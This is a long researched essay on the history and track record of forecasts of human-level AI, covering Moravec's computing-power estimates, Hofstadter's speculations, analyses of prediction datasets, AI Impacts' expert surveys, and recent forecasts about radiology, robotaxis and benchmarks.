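The computer carried out about a million instructions a second. Moravec concluded that no program, however clever, could see properly at that speed. McCarthy disagreed, maintaining that a 1960s mainframe could run human-level AI once his research programme was complete. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 had also blamed the programmers rather than machine capacity. According to Moravec, McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec thought the mainframe was ten million times too slow, and says this dispute did more than anything else to make him write for the public.

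To find out how fast a machine would have to be, he started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. He explained his reasons in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper from 1998. The retina is accessible even in living animals, and its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. Its roughly 100 million neurons send their results through a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. Moravec treated this as processing ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. A computer would therefore match the retina at:

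10 images × 1,000,000 points × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec then scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. In 1988 he arrived at about 10 trillion operations a second, 10,000 times the figure for the retina. By 1998 he had raised the estimate to 100 trillion, or 100,000 times the retina. Scaling by neuron count alone would give only 1 trillion, since the brain has about 100 billion neurons, 1,000 times as many as the retina. All these figures assume that the rest of the brain does about as much work for its size as the retina does, and that vision programs were not wasting most of their instructions.

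Moravec then estimated when computers would reach that speed at a given price. He spent months in libraries working out how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years, from clerks using pencil and paper, through mechanical calculators and vacuum-tube computers, to the silicon chips of the 1960s. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The brain's speed was a horizontal line on the same chart, and the two lines crossed about 40 years after 1988.

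The crossing date is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error, or about 3.3 doublings, moves the date by five years, and the whole range from 1 trillion to 100 trillion moves it by ten. An accurate date is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right, since a poor estimate can also produce a reasonable date.

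The first-step fallacy usually involves pointing to a clever program and saying that the rest will follow. Moravec did not do this, and he knew that his own robots were bad at seeing. But his chart showed only computing power. The crossing implies human-level AI only if suitable programs are ready at about the same time, and nothing on the chart supports that assumption.

### One book with several dates

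Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. If the supercomputer costs $10 million, the price of that computing power has to halve about every 18 months to fall to $1,000 in 20 years. The two dates therefore apply the same forecast about computing to different budgets.

The book is less clear about whether the machines would also be intelligent by then. On page 68 Moravec wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", and readers still argue over whether he meant intelligent machines or only cheap computers with enough power. He was vaguer in another passage, where he expected machines to mature into "entities as complex as ourselves" within the next century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*).

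In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected cheap machines with the necessary power in the 2020s. This was slightly earlier than his 1988 forecast even though the target was now ten times higher, which is consistent only if computing was getting cheaper faster than he had first assumed. In *Robot* (1999), he described four generations of robots, about ten years apart, with abilities comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, around 2040, a human.

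The year 2040 appeared in accounts of Moravec's views before it appeared in *Robot*. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec expected universal robots by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040. About two years earlier, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair had read *Mind Children* as an argument that machines would be people's intellectual equals by 2040.

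Some of Moravec's critics read the same book as a forecast for 2010. AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, an entry in an online list of predictions, says he allowed 22 years from 1988 and marks the forecast as incorrect, on the grounds that "the hardware extrapolation held, the capability did not". It relies on a quotation about "humanlike abilities" but gives no page number for it. According to *Hans Moravec*, a page in an index of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog also stated in 2022 that he had predicted human-level AI by 2010. But *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, calls his forecast for a $1,000 machine "remarkably accurate".

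| What the forecast is taken to be | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer does 10 trillion operations a second | 2010 | True |
| A $1,000 computer does the same | 2030 | True already, if graphics chips count |
| Machines have humanlike abilities | 2010 | False |
| Machines have humanlike abilities | About 2028 | Open |
| Robots reach human-level intelligence | 2040 | Open |

AGIRecord and Gwern largely agree about what has happened, including that the hardware arrived. They disagree about which sentence in the book to count as the forecast. The evidence that the book forecast human-level AI for 2010 is weak. That claim seems to come from treating the predicted date for the supercomputer as the date for human-level AI.

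Few people took any of these dates seriously when the book came out. The *New Yorker* reviewed it favourably, but other reviewers were hostile. According to Elon University's archive of old technology predictions, a review in the *New York Review of Books* twice used the word "horrific" for Moravec's ideas. Another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Moravec also expected robots to displace humanity and thought this desirable, a prospect that a reviewer could find appalling without having checked his calculation about computers.

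### Moravec's own verdict

In July 2026 *New York* magazine published a profile of Moravec, then 77, who had avoided publicity for about two decades. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the profile's writer, Dan Kagan-Kans, asked him whether the 1988 forecast still held. Moravec answered that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

Kagan-Kans agreed that the prediction had ended up on target and called the emphasis on computing power "genuinely brilliant", in Infobae's Spanish version, but he criticized the method. Moravec had made rough estimates of the computing power available in different periods and a doubtful estimate of the brain's capacity, then projected everything forward with Moore's law, although computing power did not grow at a constant rate after 1988.

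The criticism is fair, but the uneven growth matters less than it seems to. A forecast of this kind needs the average rate over 40 years to be about right, and a few fast years can make up for slow ones. A more serious problem is that the forecast date has not arrived. Anyone who judges the forecast favourably in 2026 is relying on expectations about the next few years, and the same objection applies to Moravec's own answer.

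He was also wrong about how the machines would work. He had expected people to design an advanced AI in modules, each with a particular ability, and to program what the machine could and could not do. A large language model develops its abilities in training, without anyone programming them individually. Moravec had worked along the corridor from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and thought Hinton's ideas were silly. He thought neural networks copied a structure that nobody understood, and in the interview he compared them to a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and expect aeroplanes to land.

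Huxiu points out that Moravec's critics had used much the same argument against him. They thought it absurd that more chips would produce intelligence when nobody knew how the brain did. The argument was reasonable but misleading both times. When asked about his foresight, Moravec said that sometimes people are just lucky.

Moravec's mistake about how AI would work also undermines the rest of his forecast. He had imagined robots as children whose every motive people would choose and write in code, and he was calm about being replaced by them. Readers found this control reassuring, but it depended on a kind of software that did not prevail. He now thinks that neural networks don't allow so much control, and that people will still have to make way for them.

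Gwern asked whether Moravec would still start from the retina or would now estimate the computing power needed for training. Moravec compared the brain with a machine running a finished program. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than using it to answer one person's question, so a computer may be powerful enough to run a mind and still be much too small to produce one. Moravec was right to focus on computing power, but his calculation covered only running a program and left out training.

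### Moravec's paradox and the order of events

Moravec is now known mainly for an observation from the same period, called Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess and abstract reasoning, are relatively easy for computers, while the skills of a one-year-old, such as recognising a face or picking up an object, take enormous amounts of computation. Moravec argued that perception and movement evolved over millions of years and became automatic, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is recent, and he expected it to be easier to reproduce.

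Moravec also had evidence from his own laboratory. He told Blair that engineers could already build pretty good legs, wheels and sensors, but robots were not moving around everywhere because "the computation isn't up to it".

The slow progress of household robots since the 1980s supports Moravec. He owns a robot vacuum cleaner, the latest of several, and says it is the first to do what he expected of such machines back then. He was already using a chatbot by the time he got it.

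Language models make Moravec's paradox harder to judge, and Gwern asked Moravec whether their success undermined it. The models write, program and reason well while robots remain clumsy, as the paradox predicts. However, Moravec's explanation implies that language should have needed little computation because it evolved late, but it took vastly more than chess. Fluent conversation may depend on much of the unconscious processing that Moravec associated with the older skills.

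Moravec's schedule has held up less well than his paradox. He expected robotics to build up from perception until it met top-down work on symbolic reasoning, and he expected his four generations of robots to match increasingly capable animals before they matched people. Instead, programs without bodies learned to hold a conversation before any robot could do the housework that a person does without thinking. Brooks had planned a similar progression from insects to humans, and it has not happened in that order either.

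### What Hofstadter thought would come first

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made his best-known forecasts in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, music and mathematics that drew many later researchers to AI. Near the end he listed ten "Questions and Speculations" about the field. He gave no dates in the well-known ones, but he did say which abilities depended on which others.

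Hofstadter thought programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but he predicted that "they will be programs of general intelligence" and not exclusively chess players. He imagined such a program declining a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In a 2019 book, Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis with Hofstadter, explained where his chess forecast came from. When he was writing in the mid-1970s, the best chess programs played like good amateurs. His friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had studied how experts choose their moves. Experts quickly recognise the kind of position they face and the strategy it calls for, while programs looked ahead through huge numbers of moves. Hearst argued that no program would reach the top without this ability to perceive patterns. Dreyfus had used much the same contrast in 1965, but Hofstadter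 went further and assumed that the ability would only come with general intelligence.

Hofstadter described human chess players accurately but wrongly inferred that a machine had to play the same way. Faster computers made looking ahead much more effective, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

Music mattered more to Hofstadter. He had speculated that a program would write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because music expresses emotions and a program would first need emotions as complex as ours. In the meantime he expected only shallow forgeries. He later said he would have staked his life on this. In the 1990s he came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that imitated the styles of famous composers. He played one of its mazurkas "in the style of Chopin" on his own piano, and its coherence troubled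 him deeply.

He then tried it on an audience at the Eastman School of Music that included teachers of theory and composition. A pianist played one little-known mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. Many of the teachers mistook each for the other. One listener praised the "large-scale, graceful chromatic modulations" of the piece he believed was genuine.

A vote on a single pair of pieces is weak evidence. Because EMI had Chopin's own works to imitate, the vote also does not show that a program could have created such a style. Hofstadter's speculation had allowed for forgeries, so the result did not strictly contradict it. But he had expected them to be shallow, and trained musicians could not hear any shallowness.

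One of Hofstadter's less famous speculations has held up better. He suspected that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because its thoughts would have no direct access to the circuits that did the arithmetic. Early large language models ran on processors that performed trillions of accurate calculations a second, yet made mistakes in long multiplication.

### From "a hundred Nobel prizes away" to 2023

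During the 1980s Hofstadter criticised symbolic AI from within the field. In his essay *Waking Up from the Boolean Dream*, he argued that the interesting part of thinking happens below the level of conscious steps, in the fraction of a second it takes to recognise one's mother. Moravec also looked for intelligence in processes that people don't notice, but he inferred that AI needed more computing power, while Hofstadter inferred that it needed a much deeper understanding of how concepts and analogies work.

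Hofstadter therefore did not expect human-level AI soon. In 2014 he recalled that it had once seemed to have no chance of arriving in his lifetime or even his children's. He liked the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that it was a hundred Nobel prizes away. Yet he had regarded Dreyfus as one of "the enemy", because Dreyfus seemed to be saying that AI was impossible, while Hofstadter thought a brain was a physical object that a computer could in principle simulate. Despite this disagreement, the two men would have given similar advice to anyone planning for the next twenty years.

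Hofstadter's confidence weakened gradually as chess programs improved. In the 1990s he organised meetings about the ideas of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whose charts of computing power owed much to Moravec. He was sceptical of Kurzweil's ideas but could not dismiss them. At Google he said he was "terrified". He told Mitchell his main fear was that what he valued most in people would turn out to be a "bag of tricks" that a simple program could reproduce. The prospect of machines becoming too clever or being misused worried him less.

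In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humans. The design of the networks particularly surprised him. He had always supposed that full human intelligence would only come from something about as complex as a brain, and would not have expected so much from a network in which signals pass in one direction.

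Hofstadter's change of mind deserves weight because he had good reason to resist it. But it is only a report of what he came to believe, and the systems that persuaded him were not human-level AI. After Deep Blue, he had concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and he went on believing that the mind was profound. He could have concluded the same about conversation in 2023, but he decided instead that the mind itself might be simpler than he had thought. The performance of these systems was consistent with either conclusion. Mitchell, who had discussed these worries with him for years and knew the same research, did not come to share his view.

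### Date, mechanism and order compared

The three men made different kinds of forecast, so a single score for each would be misleading.

| | Date | Mechanism | Order of milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Four to 400 years: too wide to judge | New concepts and many cooperating agents, not neural networks alone: unsupported so far | No clear sequence |
| Moravec | About 2028, later 2040: open | Great computing power: right. Hand-designed modules: wrong | Capable robots before human-level reasoning: doubtful |
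| Hofstadter | Beyond his children's lifetime: open, but he has abandoned it | A design about as complex as the brain: doubtful | General intelligence before unbeatable chess: wrong |

Moravec did best on dates, and he was the only one of them who measured anything. He could be badly wrong about the software and still give a plausible date because the methods that succeeded also needed a lot of computing power. If a program as efficient as McCarthy hoped for had existed, human-level AI could have arrived decades before the lines crossed on the chart. If AI had instead needed a theory that nobody could find, cheap computers would have made no difference.

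Hofstadter's forecast about chess had no date, yet it failed more clearly than anything Moravec wrote. He had said that a program could not beat every human at chess without general intelligence, and Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. Claims about the order of milestones can be tested as soon as one of them arrives, which may be long before the final goal is reached. Moravec's schedule for robots could have served as a similar early warning. The universal robots he had expected by 2010 did not exist that year, and anyone checking then would have concluded that his whole programme was running late. They would have had no reason to expect that machines would learn to talk before such robots arrived.

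## What do large collections of forecasts show?

A list of famous failures is weak evidence of what most forecasters expected, so a fairer test is to gather as many forecasts as possible and count them. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by 2018 AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of human-level AI, knew of about 1,300 public predictions of when such AI would arrive, "of varying levels of quality".

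### How 95 forecasts became 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, compiled the collection by searching the literature back to 1950.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Some people had dated only a machine below human level or a superintelligent one. He used those dates unchanged because the two kinds of forecast were about equally common. By these rules, I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years, becomes a forecast of human-level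 AI in 1994.

These rules can distort what people meant. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably have similar views, but if the second phrase counts as a range, its midpoint is only 50 years away.

The resulting dates were widely scattered. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. The most common choice was about two decades ahead. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. If everyone had picked a date at random within the next 50 years, a ten-year band would have held about 20%. The clustering is noticeable, but almost two thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range.

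A cynical explanation for forecasts of twenty years is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for the researcher to be proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala also had a more charitable reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when it will.

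### Do people expect AI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, coined the name "Maes-Garreau law" for the suspicion that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, most of the predicted dates would fall close to the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of that date.

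That test could miss people who prefer any date within their lifetime. Such people would have fewer dates to choose from as they aged. Someone who expects to live to 80 can choose a date up to 50 years away at age 30, but only 20 years away at age 60. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* therefore looked for a link between age and the predicted time to AI. The correlation was −0.017, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means the predicted time falls in a straight line as age rises, so the law doesn't describe the group, though it may fit a few individuals.

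### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that expert forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, with eight labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala seem to have treated those as the expert predictions.

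The label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts told them, so an expert who offered an argument was classed as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

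Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by who had made them, separating researchers who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

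The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people who expect success soon also have more reason to enter the field. The table can't distinguish between these explanations or show which group is right.

### What AI Impacts changed

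AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, which reduced it from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few missing predictions.

AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each forecast, where Armstrong had recorded one. The first was a year by which the person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the second was a year by which the person implied that it was still unlikely. Someone who says "AI will not be here by 2080" supplies only the second. The median was 2037 for the first and 2033 for the second. By Armstrong's method the median was 2030 both before and after the cleaning, so the median depended more on how people read the forecasts than on which entries they deleted.

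The cleaned data support the early researchers' reputation for optimism, at least among those who spoke publicly. In all six predictions from before 1980, the predicted wait for AI was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter about 1.6% of the time (1 in 2⁶ = 64). However, the predicted waits were similar before and after 2000.

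AI Impacts also compared public statements made since 2000 with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same ones. The typical difference was around a decade. Surveys would be expected to give later dates if people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

A further correction concerned past failures. Armstrong and Sotala had found that the 15 forecasts already proved wrong were spread over much the same distances as the whole collection, and inferred that newer forecasts probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person each time predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed:

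- three of the three 10-year forecasts
- two of the three 20-year forecasts
- one of the three 30-year forecasts

Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts, because short forecasts expire first. Failed forecasts should therefore tend to cover shorter periods than the full collection, even if forecasters' habits don't change. If the two groups cover similar periods, the later forecasts probably differ from the earlier ones. With only 15 failures, the evidence is weak either way, and directly comparing forecasts made before and after 2000 is a better guide.

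Forecasters could keep placing human-level AI the same number of years away without merely repeating a habit. Someone who gives it a 3% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, will give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years. If ten years pass without it and the person has no reason to revise the 3%, the estimate will again be 23 years, so the predicted date moves back ten years although the underlying belief hasn't changed.

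### Who is in the collection

Even after cleaning, the 65 forecasts were not representative. Muehlhauser objected that about 70% of them came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, many of whom talked on the same mailing lists. The third group consisted of 23 forecasts from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012 with people as varied as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. Together the groups make up 46 of the 65, or 71%. Muehlhauser counts 29 other forecasts, but he probably meant 19, since 29 would bring the total to 75.

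People who have discussed the future with each other for years don't supply 18 independent opinions. The search may also have favoured people MIRI already knew. MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser thought searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

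The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. That is too few to establish what researchers were saying over those two decades, so the collection also can't support the old joke that AI has always been twenty years away.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

One survey falls inside that gap. In 1972, Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was about to suffer from the Lighthill report, polled computer scientists about machines with adult human-level intelligence. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents rather than Muehlhauser's 67. Their answers can now be checked against the fact that nobody had built such a machine by 2022.

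| Answer in 1972 | Share | Latest year allowed | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None | Right so far |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. When Grace wrote about the survey in 2015, only the first 27% of the predictions had been proved wrong, so she could fairly say that almost three quarters had not yet failed. By 2026, 59% had failed.

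The other 42% were right that it would take more than 50 years. But that answer had no upper limit, so it also covered a forecast of 500 years and carried much less risk of being wrong than naming a date.

Most of Michie's respondents gave longer timelines than Simon had in 1960, but most were still too optimistic. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median respondent expected human-level AI after about 42 years, or around 2014.

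That estimate is rough because the respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years would probably have chosen 50. AI Impacts treats the median as 50 years, the third longest among eleven surveys it compared. The others dated from 2005 or later and mostly had medians of 20 to 40 years. Michie's respondents had watched the field for about 15 years since Dartmouth, and most of them seem to have learned something from its slow progress.

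### From 45 years away to 18

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was even odds by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Medians like these don't show how widely experts disagree. Among the 100 most cited living AI scientists, those who replied gave a median of 2050 for even odds, but a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years.

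In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) estimated by eye from a chart of surveys and individual forecasts that the median predicted date had moved about one year later for every year that passed. He suspected that people without a clear idea of the path ahead pick a figure between 10 and 50 years because less than 10 seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident.

The surveys that AI Impacts began in 2016 can be used to check whether that pattern continued. AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than the usual meaning of human-level AI, because a machine that matched people at all intellectual work but cost more to run would not qualify.

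AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appeared in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. The dates in the table are combined estimates of when the chance would reach 50%. They come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The last column gives the date researchers would have named if their estimates had stayed 45 years away.

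| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead | Date if always 45 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2069 |

Over eight years, researchers' estimates of the time left until human-level AI fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their predicted date earlier.

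The largest change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts describes the fourteen months between them as eventful, and ChatGPT was released in that time. But AI Impacts also changed whom it asked, which may explain part of the shift. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two conferences, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers from six venues. The next survey also drew on six venues, and the date moved another five years closer.

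These revisions are good evidence that researchers weren't repeating a fixed number out of habit. They are also a reason to distrust any single survey, because within two years a broadly similar group had moved the 2022 date forward by 17 years.

The sample has weaknesses that could push the date in opposite directions. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, which fell to 1,580 replies after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. If people with early access to the newest systems expect faster progress, the combined date is too late. But according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make expert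 forecasts decades too early.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations. The second group estimated when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 survey, that group's date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks.

The two dates should be much closer together. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the occupation question was about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves, but the researchers as a group gave incompatible answers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why.

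Even the direction of change can depend on the question. *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on a prediction market, gives the dates for occupations as 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers seemed to become slightly more optimistic about tasks and considerably more pessimistic about occupations. Both dates became earlier after 2022, which makes that shift more convincing than either date alone.

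AI Impacts also asked for answers in two forms. In the "fixed probabilities" version, participants named the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach, say, 50%. In the "fixed years" version, they gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by a stated year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such changes in framing can produce substantially different results.

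The second version also leaves more work for the analyst. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance within 20 years and a 40% chance within 50 years, but doesn't say when the chance reaches 50%. If the probability keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 50% after 65 years, but if it levels off at 45%, it never does. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. A precise date such as 2042 therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices.

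Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The poll was small and came almost two years after AI Impacts collected its latest answers, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher could consistently believe that AGI in this sense already exists and that machines won't do every task better and more cheaply than people until 2042.

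## How have forecasts made since 2015 turned out?

Since 2015, researchers, executives and sceptics have made many forecasts about hospitals, cars, standard tests and company revenues, with deadlines of ten years or less. Most of those deadlines have passed, so anyone can compare the claims and their dates with what happened, which isn't yet possible for a forecast for 2042.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year deadline is November 2026.

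The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

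Hinton's claim about performance is harder to judge, because software matches radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding one condition in one type of scan. But according to Mousa, radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. If software halved their reading time, they would save about a sixth of their working hours, and a rising number of scans could easily fill those hours. Senator made a similar point about expert systems for diagnosis. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

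### Driverless cars

Two forecasts about driverless taxis did not come true. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service as a taxi by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said he expected more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counted none of them as fulfilled. His standard is strict, because he counts a car as self-driving only if nobody helps it, even remotely.

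Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of 2025 it was also in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and one estimate from that August put its fleet in the five cities at about 1,800 cars. It planned to add five more cities in 2026. That summer, Brooks still expected Waymo to succeed (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026), although it had cut back its freeway driving in May after several safety incidents.

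Waymo's competitors are well behind. Amazon's Zoox serves small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's robotaxis still had a person on board or in a car following them, according to Brooks. General Motors closed its service, Cruise, in December 2024.

Waymo's cars also rely on more human help than passengers can see. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or to turn left instead of right, though they don't steer it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm this first. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the backlog of requests left stationary cars blocking junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

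If a taxi with remote helpers counts as driverless, the first one arrived about when Ford had promised, though a different company ran it and it covered only a small area. Otherwise, the promise remains unfulfilled. Either way, robotaxis are spreading years later than the executives promised.

### The contest that underestimated mathematics

The best-known forecasts that underestimated AI progress came from a contest to predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to run it. Forecasters estimated the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The table gives the first year's results.

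| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

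The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. When Steinhardt published the forecasts, he was surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected.

Nearly all of that error in the first year came from one language model, Minerva, which Google announced in the last days before the deadline. The best score published before then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited two weeks, the forecast of 12.7% for 2022 would have counted as too optimistic. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test, and it was about three years too slow.

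The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its 2022 forecasting tournament. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) about AI performance on MATH, MMLU, and a reading test, and about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave a probability of 24.6% to what AI systems achieved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

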